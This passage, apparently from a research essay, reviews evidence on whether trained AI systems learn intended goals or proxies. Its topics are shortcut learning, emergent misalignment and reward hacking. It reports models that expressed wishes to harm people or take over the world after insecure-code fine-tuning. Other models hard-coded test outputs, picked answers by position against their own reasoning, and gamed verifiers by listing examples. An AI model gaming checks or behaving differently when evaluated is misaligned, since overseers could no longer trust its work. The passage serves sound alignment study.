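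An invented example shows how the intended goal could lose its advantage as training examples accumulate. Suppose graders reward the more beneficial answer in 97 per cent of cases, and a flattering but less useful one in the other 3 per cent. The rule "give the answer that benefits the user" needs corrections for those 3 per cent, which add about 0.19 bits per example to its description length, the measure used for grammar and surface cues. The rule "give the answer the grader will approve of" needs no corrections. If pretraining has made the benefit rule 200 bits simpler to describe than the approval rule, its total description length is shorter only up to about 1,000 examples, after which the approval rule's is shorter.

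In the grammar experiments, more evidence against the shortcut favoured the intended rule, but here more data favours the proxy because the reward is wrong in some cases. A head start from pretraining can delay this result but can't prevent it if training continues long enough with the same errors.

Later training might also produce a goal that no persona has. Marks and colleagues imagine developers who reward a model for keeping users engaged. The model could learn a simple mechanism that switches personas until one holds the user's attention. Each persona might be harmless, and none would aim to maximise engagement, but the system as a whole would. Marks and colleagues expect such a mechanism to be crude and its aim to be predictable from the training, so the aim would be more like a familiar proxy than an alien purpose.

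Another difficulty is that a learned concept may match the human one on ordinary cases but differ from it when a system searches hard for whatever scores highest. Image classifiers have this problem with *adversarial examples*, pictures with changes too small for people to notice that completely change the classifier's answer. Davis considers this a serious risk for a system that uses a learned idea of "good" to choose among extreme options.

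He also reports grounds for optimism. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo trained classifiers on such altered pictures until small changes no longer fooled them, then searched for larger changes that did. Changes of size 30, on a scale where two photographs typically differ by about 130, altered both the classifiers' answers and people's judgements. Random changes of the same size had no effect on people. The improved classifiers' boundaries between animals had apparently become much like those of humans. However, this took deliberate training, and the researchers could specify in advance what counted as a small change to a picture, whereas nobody has a comparable measure for changes to a plan of action.

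### Whether training gives the same result twice

Part of the disagreement is about whether the outcome of training is regular or chaotic. If it is regular, a network's data and design largely determine how it generalises, and researchers can study the pattern in advance. If it is chaotic, small accidents during training lead to very different behaviour in new situations. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in their book that an AI system's preferences might be chaotic enough that training it twice would produce different ones.

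McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, ran such a test with a small language model. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the sentence pairs in MNLI, starting from the same pretrained network each time and varying only the starting values of the small added classifier and the order of the examples.

The 100 models performed almost identically on new MNLI pairs. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6 to 84.8 per cent, and any two of them agreed on 93.1 per cent of labels on average. They differed much more on HANS, the test built to expose shortcuts. In one group of questions, the models had to judge whether a sentence like "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". The worst model got none of these right, and the best got 66.2 per cent. The models were reasonably consistent in five of the six main categories of HANS. Nearly all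 the variation was in the sixth, where the second sentence rearranges words from the first but does not follow from it.

This result counts against a strong form of step 4. All 100 models began with the same representations, yet chance differences in fine-tuning had a large effect on which rule they used. The spread may be somewhat exaggerated, because McCoy and colleagues stopped after three passes through the data. In the experiments by Tu and colleagues, accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth pass, so some of the 100 models might have learned the better rule with more training.

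Later work suggests that the models had settled into distinct solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues sorted the same 100 models by whether a path of low error connects them, meaning that one model's parameters can be changed gradually into another's without the error rising. This produced almost the same two groups as sorting them by accuracy on the word-overlap questions. The models that used syntax lay in a different region of low error from those that matched words.

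Larger models can vary more between fine-tuning runs than smaller ones. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of the error rate between runs was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. After correction for chance variation due to the particular test set, the standard deviations were 0.21 and 2.08, which means the larger model had about 100 times as much variance. These are differences in ordinary accuracy, so they reflect unstable fine-tuning and do not necessarily show that some runs learned one rule and others another.

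Other findings suggest that separately trained networks are similar. Draxler and colleagues reported in 2018 that continuous low-error paths connect such networks. Moschella and colleagues found in 2022 that models trained on different data can develop internal representations so similar that one model can use another's without further training. Both findings are compatible with what McCoy and colleagues observed. Networks with low error on the training task can still behave differently on conflict cases, and two networks with the same representations can weight them differently, as retraining classifiers' last layers showed.

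Outcomes that varied unpredictably between training runs would damage the default-goal argument, but consistent outcomes help it only if they are the intended ones. Classifiers trained on Waterbirds consistently rely on the background instead of the bird. Variation has a practical advantage for developers who have a good test where the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers, because they can train several models and keep the best. Someone could have used HANS to pick whichever of the 100 BERTs relied most on syntax, but without it they would have had no reason to prefer one to another.

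### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and co-authors found that narrow fine-tuning can change a language model's behaviour far outside the subject of the training. They trained models to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests. The models expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, mentions that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected.

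Marks and colleagues explain the effect by asking what sort of character would insert a security flaw that nobody requested. Bayes' rule makes their explanation more precise. For a request x and a response y,

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, character) · P(character)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model assigns a 98 per cent probability to the Assistant being decent and 2 per cent to its being malicious. A decent assistant writes insecure code without being asked 1 per cent of the time, and a malicious one 50 per cent. One training example of such code raises the probability of malice from 2 to about 51 per cent, and a second raises it to about 98 per cent. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would usually supply it, and the probability of malice would stay at about 2 per cent.

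The last case matches an experiment. When researchers trained models on the same insecure code but changed the prompts to request it explicitly, a technique known as inoculation prompting, broad misalignment did not develop. Marks and colleagues think that treating fine-tuning as literally applying Bayes' rule is probably too strong, but in both cases the effect goes in the direction the rule predicts. Wang and colleagues also found a "toxic persona" feature inside OpenAI's GPT-4o that grew more active after fine-tuning on data such as insecure code. Amplifying the feature made misaligned answers more common, and suppressing it made them less common. In pretraining text, the same feature responds to quotations from morally dubious characters.

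The calculation leaves out a third character, who is decent in everything except programming and always writes insecure code. This character fits the training data at least as well as the malicious one does, so the data cannot explain why models do not learn it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) investigates why models learn the general solution rather than the narrow one. It first shows that a narrow solution is possible by training models with a penalty on changes in behaviour outside the training subject. These models gave bad medical advice but answered other questions normally.

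Soligo and colleagues found the general solution "more stable and more efficient" than the narrow one. A solution is more efficient if it fits the training data equally well with a smaller change to the model, and more stable if small disturbances worsen that fit less. A commenter on an earlier post about the work, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, offers the intuitive explanation that a change of personality applies to every input, while a narrow rule requires the model to detect the subject and make its behaviour depend on it.

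The availability account applies here too, although the idea the model learns is an unusual one. "Be malicious" would be far too complicated for a network without pretraining to learn, but for a language model it is simpler than "give bad advice about medicine only".

Supporters of the default-goal argument can point out that the emergent behaviour was recognisably human villainy rather than something alien. If models represent good and bad conduct as broad traits, the effects of training on good conduct in a limited range of tasks should also spread widely. The effect also seems consistent across models, as *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by the same group, reports that separate fine-tuned models come to represent misalignment in similar ways.

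Pessimists can reply that they have been predicting this kind of result, in which the training data specifies a narrow behaviour and the model acquires a broad disposition that nobody asked for. A process can be regular even if the people who use it can't predict it, and the surveyed experts did not predict this result. The same broad generalization that would spread good conduct would also spread the effects of a small amount of bad training data, including data that developers include by mistake.

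Both readings are fair. Emergent misalignment supports step 3, because fine-tuning brought out something the model already represented, and it shows that broad character traits can be more available than narrow rules. It is little evidence for or against step 4. The training data favoured bad conduct from the start, so the experiments do not show which trait a model would acquire if helping users and pleasing graders looked the same in training.

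### Changing what the text says about AI

If later training selects from what pretraining supplies, changing the pretraining text should change the result. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text with varying amounts of discussion of AI behaviour. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI notably increased misaligned behaviour, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent. Post-training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

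Because the researchers controlled the training text, this is stronger evidence for steps 1 to 3 than any comparison of finished models. But the score of 45 per cent came from models trained without the additional good examples, so in this experiment ordinary text did not reliably make the intended character the default, and someone had to add examples of it. Marks and colleagues draw the same practical conclusion from the persona selection model, and recommend adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training text, especially for traits that are rare in fiction, such as being comfortable with being switched off.

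Training a model on descriptions of a behaviour can be enough to produce it, even when the descriptions come after pretraining and contain no examples. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training had included no demonstrations of this. Descriptions can also produce undesirable habits. Hua and colleagues trained a model on documents stating that it adds a certain kind of annotation to its code only when it is being evaluated, and it began to do so when it could infer that it was being evaluated.

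These interventions change which character a model is likely to adopt, as the charter texts did for the model that had to choose between its charter and profit. They do not change the reward the model later receives. Tice and colleagues measured how much of the effect remained after post-training in a model far smaller than today's leading systems. Their result does not show how much would remain after long reinforcement learning that rewards a shortcut more than it rewards acting as the described character would.

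## Spurious cues learned when language models are trained by reinforcement

Pretraining may make the intended behaviour more likely at the start, but reinforcement learning can still teach a language model a shortcut. Some experiments test for this much as Waterbirds did. During training, an irrelevant cue accompanies the right choice, as water accompanied waterbirds. The experiments then test the model on cases where the cue and the right choice conflict, to see whether it follows the cue. They reward the model correctly throughout training, unlike *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), where models learned to exploit a weak checker.

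### Availability when rewards replace labels

Lovering and colleagues found that language models fine-tuned on labels tend to use whichever feature is easier to extract. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues adapted their experiment to use rewards instead of labels, to test whether the same tendency appears in reinforcement learning.

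GPT-2 continued the beginning of a film review, and another model scored how positive the text was. Positive text earned a high reward if the prompt contained the target feature (the intended cue), and negative text did otherwise. In one task, each prompt began with a rating out of ten. The target feature was a high rating, and the spurious feature was the word "review" after the rating.

Most training prompts had both the target feature and the spurious feature, or neither. A chosen share had only the spurious feature and served as counterexamples to the shortcut. Prompts with only the target feature appeared in the test but not in training. The table gives the target's relative availability, which is the shortcut's description length divided by the target's. It also gives the share of counterexamples the model needed before it earned a high reward on prompts with only the spurious feature.

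| Target feature | Spurious feature | Relative availability of target | Counterexamples needed, as a share of all training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces | Dash at the start | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| High rating | The word "review" | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| "Film" in place of "movie" | The word "a" | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Dollar sign, in second place | Hash sign | 1.33 | None |
| Dollar sign, in first place | Hash sign | 1.58 | None |
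| Dash at the start | Even number of spaces | 5.64 | None |

Harder targets needed more counterexamples, as the availability account predicts. The shares are fractions of all training prompts, including those without the cue, so the cue is misleading in a larger fraction of the prompts that contain it. At a share of 0.05, 1,000 prompts include 50 with only the spurious feature, 475 with both features and 475 with neither. The word "review" is then misleading in 50 of the 525 prompts that contain it, or 9.5 per cent.

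With a share of 0.5, the dash is misleading two thirds of the time, and a model that always writes negative text is right on 750 prompts in 1,000. GPT-2 may have learned to do that. Its reward fell sharply on prompts with both features, and Cruz and colleagues suggest that it behaved as if the target were never present. The top row therefore shows that the model stopped relying on the dash, but not that it learned to count spaces.

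Results were also mixed on prompts with only the target feature, where more counterexamples raised the reward in the rating task but not in most of the other tasks. The model may have learned a separate response to each of the three kinds of prompt in its training, in which case it would have no rule for a fourth kind.

The top and bottom rows use the same two features with their roles reversed. Without counterexamples, the training prompts and rewards are essentially the same in both tasks, and GPT-2 relied on the dash in both, which counted as the intended behaviour in one task and as a shortcut in the other. This result is good evidence that ease of extraction decides the outcome, but it also means the six tasks are not six independent comparisons. The difference between 0.57 and 0.65 is also barely larger than the measurement error.

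Cruz and colleagues discarded runs in which the model failed to earn a high reward on prompts with neither feature, arguing that developers would also discard a model that trained so badly. Discarding them makes sense if the question is what successful training produces. But if training failed more often when the target was hard to extract, the remaining runs are a selected sample.

The same relationship appeared in a larger version of GPT-2, in a task about toxic language, and in a small network without pretraining that was rewarded for writing rising or falling sequences of digits. With a counterexample share of 0.1, this small network earned more than 0.9 of the maximum reward when the target was about as available as the shortcut, but it never earned a high reward on the conflict cases when the target was much harder to extract.

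These results give some support to the half of premise 2 that experiments on classifiers could not test, because the same mechanism seems to operate without labels. They are weaker evidence about agents, since GPT-2 wrote one short text per prompt and had no tools.

### A label that triggers web searches

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to follow instructions. The model could search the web or run Python code, and it received a reward only for a correct final answer.

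The training set had 500 factual questions, which usually call for a search, and 500 mathematics problems, where code can help. Training ran for 30 steps of 64 questions each, with eight attempts per question, so it covered the whole set about twice.

In each run, the researchers added one cue to every factual question and none to the mathematics problems. The cue was a label that looked like an entry in a web index, the tag "reference", or an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. None of these affects whether a question requires a search. An agent could earn the full reward by searching either when a question was factual or when it saw the cue.

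To find out which rule the agent had learned, Yang and colleagues gave it mathematics problems in pairs that were identical except for the cue. Their measure of the shortcut is

rise = search rate with the cue − search rate without it

On GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, the agent trained with the web-index label searched at a rate of 40.1 per cent when the label was present and 0.9 per cent when it was absent, a rise of 39.2 points. The rise was only 1.4 points for an agent trained on the same questions without the label, and 0.1 points for the original model. The label therefore had almost no effect until training paired it with factual questions.

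| Cue in training | Mathematics test | Search rate with cue (%) | Search rate without cue (%) | Rise (points) | Rise if training had no cue (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | DeepMath | 22.6 | 2.7 | 19.9 | −0.3 |
| Web-index label | GSM8K | 40.1 | 0.9 | 39.2 | 1.4 |
| "Reference" tag | DeepMath | 9.5 | 1.8 | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| "Reference" tag | GSM8K | 21.3 | 1.2 | 20.1 | 1.4 |
| Answer instruction | DeepMath | 23.4 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 1.5 |
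| Answer instruction | GSM8K | 9.5 | 0.0 | 9.5 | 1.8 |

A developer who checked only final answers could easily have missed the extra searches, because most of them evidently did no harm. The agent got 83.0 per cent of the GSM8K problems right with the web-index label and 84.4 per cent without it. A classifier that relies on the background gives a wrong label when the background conflicts with the object, whereas this agent could take the shortcut and still answer correctly.

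Yang and colleagues trained the agent once for each condition. Fine-tuning results can vary greatly between runs, as they did across the 100 copies of BERT, so the exact effect sizes are unreliable. For example, "reference" could have had less effect than the web-index label by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the overall pattern, because all three cues produced a clear rise on both tests. No one seems to have published a replication yet.

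### Competence or reward

Yang and colleagues also tried the reverse experiment. They added cues that suggest programming, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the mathematics problems, and tested whether the cues led the agent to run Python on factual questions. The cues had no clearly larger effect on this agent than on agents trained without them.

They attribute the difference to competence. Over the 30 steps, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45 to about 75 per cent, while accuracy on the mathematics problems stayed between 45 and 50 per cent. They argue that a cue becomes attached to a tool only when the agent has learned to use that tool well. They add a worrying implication, that agents may become more prone to shortcuts as they become more capable.

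Two tasks, one that the agent learned and one that it did not, are limited evidence for this conclusion. The tasks also differ in subject, tool and how much the tool helps.

Another possible explanation is how reinforcement learning assigns credit. A tool call gains credit only if attempts that include it earn more reward than average. Searching clearly helped with factual questions, so training made searches more likely on prompts that happened to contain the cue. If Python made little difference to the mathematics problems, Python calls earned no net credit, so training did not link them to the cue.

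If the competence explanation is right, an agent that already searches well should be the most vulnerable to a new cue. Under the credit explanation, it should be fairly safe, because it would search on nearly every factual question anyway and those searches would earn little extra credit. Researchers could test this by taking an agent that already searches reliably and training it further on factual questions with a cue it has never seen. The published experiment cannot separate the two explanations because the agent learned the tool and the cue during the same 30 steps.

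### What the cue means

To separate the effect of the agent's competence from that of the cue's meaning, Yang and colleagues swapped the cues. They added the programming cues to the factual questions, where the agent did learn its task, and kept the questions, the tool and the perfect correlation the same. The notebook header then raised searches on DeepMath by 3.5 points, and no other rise was above 0.5 points. When they added the search cues to the mathematics problems, Python calls did not clearly rise, which fits either explanation of the earlier failure.

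Only the web-index label led to many searches, although a notebook header is probably about as easy to detect, since both are fixed strings at the start of a prompt. The difference seems to depend on how easily the model can connect the cue with searching. Text on the web often associates indexes and references with looking things up, so pretrained knowledge may have helped the shortcut form.

This complicates the case for pretraining. In the grammar experiments, more pretraining made a model more likely to use the intended rule. Here, pretraining may have favored a wrong rule because that rule also made sense. Knowing what things usually mean can make any meaningful rule easier for a model to learn, including one the designers didn't intend.

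The experiment did not include a meaningless cue, such as a random string, so it leaves another explanation open. The notebook header strongly suggests Python, which may have interfered with an association with searching. If so, a cue's meaning does not have to match the tool, but a clashing meaning protects the agent from learning the association. The results on DeepMath give this some support. The answer instruction had the largest effect of the three cues there even though it has little to do with searching, although Yang and colleagues point out that retrieval systems often use the same format. The "reference" tag, which is plainly about looking things up, had the smallest effect. The researchers also sorted the cues by their own judgement and did not measure how closely the model associated each one with a tool.

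### How reliable the cue has to be

For the answer instruction, Yang and colleagues varied how often the cue accompanied a factual question in training.

| Training examples with the cue that called for a search | Rise on DeepMath (points) | Rise on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

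The effect disappeared at 70 per cent and below. If this threshold is real, weaker correlations in training data may do little harm. But strong correlations can occur without anyone planting them, as in the celebrity photographs, where few of the blond people are men. Each row also comes from a single run with one cue, and the researchers leave open whether the threshold applies elsewhere.

The shortcut survived a surprising number of counterexamples. It persisted at 80 per cent, when one in five prompts with the cue was a mathematics problem, whereas the CoinRun agent improved greatly when only 2 per cent of levels had a displaced coin. Much of the difference is probably because counterexamples correct a shortcut only if following it reduces the reward. An agent that runs past the coin loses its reward, but one that makes a needless search can ignore the results and still collect it.

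### Rewarding the decision to search

Yang and colleagues then gave needless searches a cost. Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether a competent model could have answered the question without each tool call. The reward became

total reward = 1 for a correct answer − 0.5 for each unnecessary call

The reward for a correct answer is 1 with no unnecessary calls, 0.5 with one, and 0 with two. A wrong answer without any calls also gets 0.

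This removed the effect. With the web-index label, it cut searches on GSM8K from 40.1 to 0.2 per cent and eliminated the rise. Accuracy with the label was 92.8 per cent, compared with 83.0 under the ordinary reward. The designers had to know to supervise the choice of tool, but didn't need to know what the cue was.

An agent that had stopped searching would also score zero on this test. Yang and colleagues report the new reward's effects only on mathematics problems, so it is unclear whether the agent still searched when a factual question required it.

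Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HiPRAG*, warn of exactly this danger. They point out that a penalty on searches can teach a model to avoid them even when it needs them, and they use a bonus instead. An agent that gives a correct answer in the required format earns

1 + λ × (appropriate steps / all steps)

where λ sets the size of the bonus. To judge a search, they put the same query to the model without the search tool. If it gives an equivalent answer, the search was unnecessary. To judge a step without a search, another model checks whether its content is correct.

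Unnecessary searches fell from over 27 per cent of all searches in earlier systems to 2.3 per cent. However, 29 per cent of the steps without a search still contained an error that a search might have prevented. Wu and colleagues' experiment suggests that unnecessary searches are much easier to remove than missing ones, and the GSM8K test can detect only unnecessary ones. They did not plant a cue, so the experiment does not test shortcuts directly.

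### Answer position in larger models

A 7-billion-parameter model is small by current standards. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* extends the range somewhat by testing ten models from three families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and up to three runs of each. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar turned GSM8K problems into multiple-choice questions and trained the models on 1,266 of them, always with the correct answer as option A. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the options shuffled.

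Some models adopted the shortcut almost completely. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters chose option A 94 per cent of the time and got 31 per cent of answers right. When trained with shuffled options, it chose A 26 per cent of the time and got 82 per cent right. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems. Size alone can't explain the difference, since one of those Qwen models has 7 billion parameters, fewer than the Llama model.

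The model often worked out the right answer and then chose A anyway. In one case it calculated that one drink cost 2 dollars more than another, which was option D, but selected A. The table shows how often the model selected a wrong option even though a judge model found that its reasoning supported the correct one.

| Model | Trained with shuffled options (%) | Trained with the answer always at A (%) | After 200 further steps with shuffled options (%) |
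|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 11 | 43 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 6 | 66 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2 | 29 | 11 |

A stricter check, which looked for the correct number in the reasoning, gave 19 per cent instead of 66 for the 3-billion-parameter model, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the measure. Either way, the model kept the ability but did not use it in its final choice, which resembles the Waterbirds networks that had learned to recognise birds but still classified by background.

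The training method probably made the model more likely to learn the shortcut. Training had three stages, and in the first two the model had to commit to an option before writing any reasoning. Under those conditions, picking A is much easier than solving a word problem. A model that wrote its reasoning first throughout training might have learned the shortcut less often.

Results from the Qwen2.5 family also need some caution. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math scored higher on standard tests even after training with random or wrong rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that such training leads the model to retrieve memorised answers. All of the tool-use results come from a Qwen2.5 model, so repeating them with another model family is more important than usual.

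### Shortcuts that nobody planted

In all these experiments the researchers planted the cue themselves. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) instead found shortcuts in existing data sets about what people in a story believe. In one of these, Hi-ToM, the answer is usually where an object was when a certain character left the room, so a model that always gives that location gets 95 per cent of the questions right without reasoning about beliefs.

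Models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained on another flawed data set, ExploreToM, reached between 93 and 96 per cent accuracy on new questions of the same kind after either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. On Hi-ToM, all the trained models scored between 31 and 35 per cent, below the 38.5 and 43.6 per cent that the two models scored before this training. Training on rewards instead of labels made almost no difference. Because Hi-ToM has a shortcut of its own, it is not a clean conflict test, and we cannot tell from the low scores which rule the models had learned.

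On data without obvious shortcuts, reinforcement learning with written reasoning did better than supervised fine-tuning. On one such set, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 89.1 per cent with reinforcement learning and 83.1 per cent with supervised fine-tuning. Zhong and colleagues therefore blame the data, not the training method. Their conclusion agrees with *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), which compared supervised fine-tuning with two methods that learn from preferences about responses. Stronger spurious correlations often, but not always, made results worse, and no method was best on every task.

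Agents that act over many steps can also come to depend on incidental features. In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to do household tasks in a text-based world. Two of the models succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time with the prompt format used in training but did worse when the same information came in a different format. Because the format never varied in training, the agent could not have used it to choose between actions. The drop in performance is a loss of capability and does not show that the agent had learned a different rule.

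### Whether following a cue amounts to a goal

The agent that searches when it sees a web-index label does not meet the criteria for having a goal, because a simple rule explains its behaviour. Yang and colleagues did not test whether its choices are coherent. Brown and Young tested coherence with pairs of objects in mazes, and prompts that combine cues for two different tools would allow a similar test here.

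If this agent has a goal at all, it is more plausibly the intended one. It usually reached the right answer despite the needless searches, so it seems to have been working towards a correct answer with a mistaken habit about when to search.

A shortcut of this kind can still look like a bad goal. Mishra and colleagues asked their models to choose between earning money by killing people (option A) and earning it through honest work (option B). After arithmetic training in which the answer was always A, the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters chose killing in 84 per cent of 50 attempts, up from 4 per cent before the training. When the researchers swapped the options, the figure fell to zero. The model had learned to pick a position, but someone who saw only the original order might have concluded that the training had made it violent.

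Testing premise 4 would require a cue that is itself an outcome the agent could bring about in several ways. Suppose developers reward an agent for repairing faulty programs, and every successful repair in training also shortens the program. They could then give the agent programs whose repair requires extra lines, and block the simplest ways of shortening them. If the agent kept finding new ways to shorten the code at the expense of the repair, it would have a proxy goal rather than just a habit of deleting lines.

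## Exploiting a flawed reward compared with learning a shortcut

The agent that searched the web whenever it saw a label learned this habit under a correct reward. Much of the other evidence people cite for shortcuts in current agents comes from *reward hacking*, where a faulty grader gives full marks to work that does not do what the designers asked. Reward hacking can arise for a different reason from a classifier's reliance on grass, and the classifier results are much less relevant to it.

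### One agent and two failures

Suppose an agent is trained to repair faulty programs, and an expert checks every repair thoroughly and rewards only programs that work. In all the training programs, the fault happens to be in the most recently edited file. The agent might learn to search for the fault, or it might learn to look only in the most recently edited file. Both rules earn the same reward in training, but the second is a shortcut that fails when the fault is in another file.

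Now suppose that three fixed tests replace the expert. The agent can write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. The program is still broken, but the agent gets the full reward of 1. If this trick always works and an honest repair succeeds 60 per cent of the time, the average reward is 1 for the trick and 0.6 for the honest repair.

With correct labels or rewards, the shortcut and the intended rule score equally in training, so something else, such as availability, determines which one the model learns. With a flawed reward, the exploit scores as well as the intended rule or better because the grader makes a mistake. To find out which kind of failure has occurred, a designer can apply the training reward to a case where the two rules give different results. If the reward favors the intended rule, the agent has learned a shortcut. The expert, for example, would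 give nothing to an agent that looked in the wrong file. If the trick still earns the reward, as it would with the three tests, the agent is exploiting a flawed reward.

The classifiers trained on Waterbirds had correct labels, and the experiments showed which of several high-scoring rules they learned to use. If someone had labelled thousands of camels as cows, the labels would explain why the network called camels cows, without any theory of availability. Similarly, we can expect agents to exploit a grader's mistakes without the classifier results, which do not predict it. Reports of reward hacking therefore do little to confirm premise 2, that a general cause makes networks prefer available features, though they would be just as worrying if no classifier had ever relied on a background.

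Availability could still matter in a smaller way. An exploit and an honest solution sometimes earn the same reward, and a grader may have several loopholes. In either case, the model could learn whichever option it finds easiest.

### Why no finite check is complete

One reply is that there is no sharp line between the two failures. Three tests are like a training set with three examples. A correctly repaired program passes them, but so does code that merely recognises the inputs, just as "cow" and "grass" both fit the training photographs. That code would fail a fourth test, but other wrong programs would pass all four. Since no finite check can rule out every wrong program, one could describe every flawed reward as underspecified.

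Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a result that supports this reply. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automated check supplies the reward, for example by running code against tests. They assume that the check accepts every correct answer but may also accept some wrong ones. The average reward is then

p_G + p_H

where p_G is the probability that the model gives a correct answer, and p_H is the probability that it gives a wrong answer that passes. Training depends only on the sum. To use invented figures, if p_G falls from 0.3 to 0.2 while p_H rises from 0.1 to 0.7, the average reward rises from 0.4 to 0.9, although the model is now right less often.

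Moya and colleagues compare two cases that use the same check and training procedure. In one, every accepted answer is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. Because the training calculation doesn't depend on whether an answer is really correct, the complete training record, with every answer, reward and gradient, has the same probability distribution in both cases. No monitor that reads only this record can detect the wrong answers.

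They also work out when training goes wrong. Let p be the share of answers that the check accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. At any moment, correctness falls while the reward rises if

p · dq/dt > (1 − q) · dp/dt

and the reward is still increasing. The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift towards wrong ones, and the right side is the correctness gained as the check accepts more answers. One of the two forces acting on q grows with q itself, because wrong answers that pass contribute to training in proportion to how common they are. Exploitation can therefore reinforce itself. The other force can oppose it, if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour them over exploits. The analysis treats training as a smooth process and ignores the noise of sampling.

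Incomplete checks are common. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports a search for patches that pass a task's tests but behave differently from the known correct patch. The search found such patches for 23 of 100 tasks sampled from SWE-bench Pro V2, a set of software problems, but for only 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), researchers asked three frontier models to cheat on 1,860 tasks without showing them the grader's code, and the models found exploits for 22 per cent. These figures measure how often a deliberate search finds a loophole, and ordinary training may find one less often.

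Closing one loophole may leave others. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes a simulation in which models kept finding new loopholes through 100 rounds of patching. Later outputs often kept the same exploit but looked more compliant with the patch's wording. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) argues more generally that adding a second grader or a monitor creates a new reward that will have its own errors.

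The reply is right that the training signal does not distinguish the two cases, but they are worth keeping apart because their remedies differ. When the reward is correct, as in CoinRun, more varied training cases can be enough. For the repair agent, more programs graded by the same kind of incomplete tests would only give it more chances to exploit the gaps in them. Its designers have to improve the grader or add new information about which answers are correct. Moya and colleagues add new information by having someone audit a selection of accepted answers, then using the results to correct the training. This correction reversed the fall in a language model's correctness, which had been dropping while its reward rose.

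### When the grader is itself a classifier

The classifier results apply directly when the grader is a neural network. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict people's ratings, because asking people to rate every answer would cost too much. This network learns from labelled examples, much as an image classifier does, and it can learn a shortcut even if every rating is correct. For instance, if people's preferred answers are usually longer, the network may reward length. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes response length as a persistent target of reward hacking unless developers separate it from quality.

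*Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* describes how a reward model's failure passes to the agent. The reward model makes mistakes on cases unlike its training data, and the agent then learns to produce such cases, so a shortcut in the reward model becomes a flawed reward for the agent. Premises 1 and 2 help to predict where the reward model will go wrong, but not whether the agent will acquire a goal.

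### Listing the trains instead of finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* concerns a task on the border between exploiting a flawed reward and learning a shortcut. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues gave language models puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and gives each train's direction, east or west. The model has to find a minimal logical rule that explains the directions.

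In the simplest illustration, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. The intended answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. A model can instead answer that train0 goes east and train1 goes west, which repeats the examples and gives no general rule. A checker that only compares the predicted directions with the given ones accepts both answers.

The researchers tell them apart by renaming the objects and checking the same answer again. Train0 becomes t1, train1 becomes t2, and the cars are renamed too, but their colours and other attributes stay the same. The rule about red cars still gives the right directions. The list fails because it mentions train0, which is no longer in the puzzle. An answer that passes the original check but fails after the renaming counts as an exploit. This is a conflict test, and it works on commercial models because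 it requires only the final answer.

The benchmark has 1,000 puzzles at 20 levels of difficulty. GPT-5-mini produced no exploits at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Together, all the models produced 40 exploits in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones.

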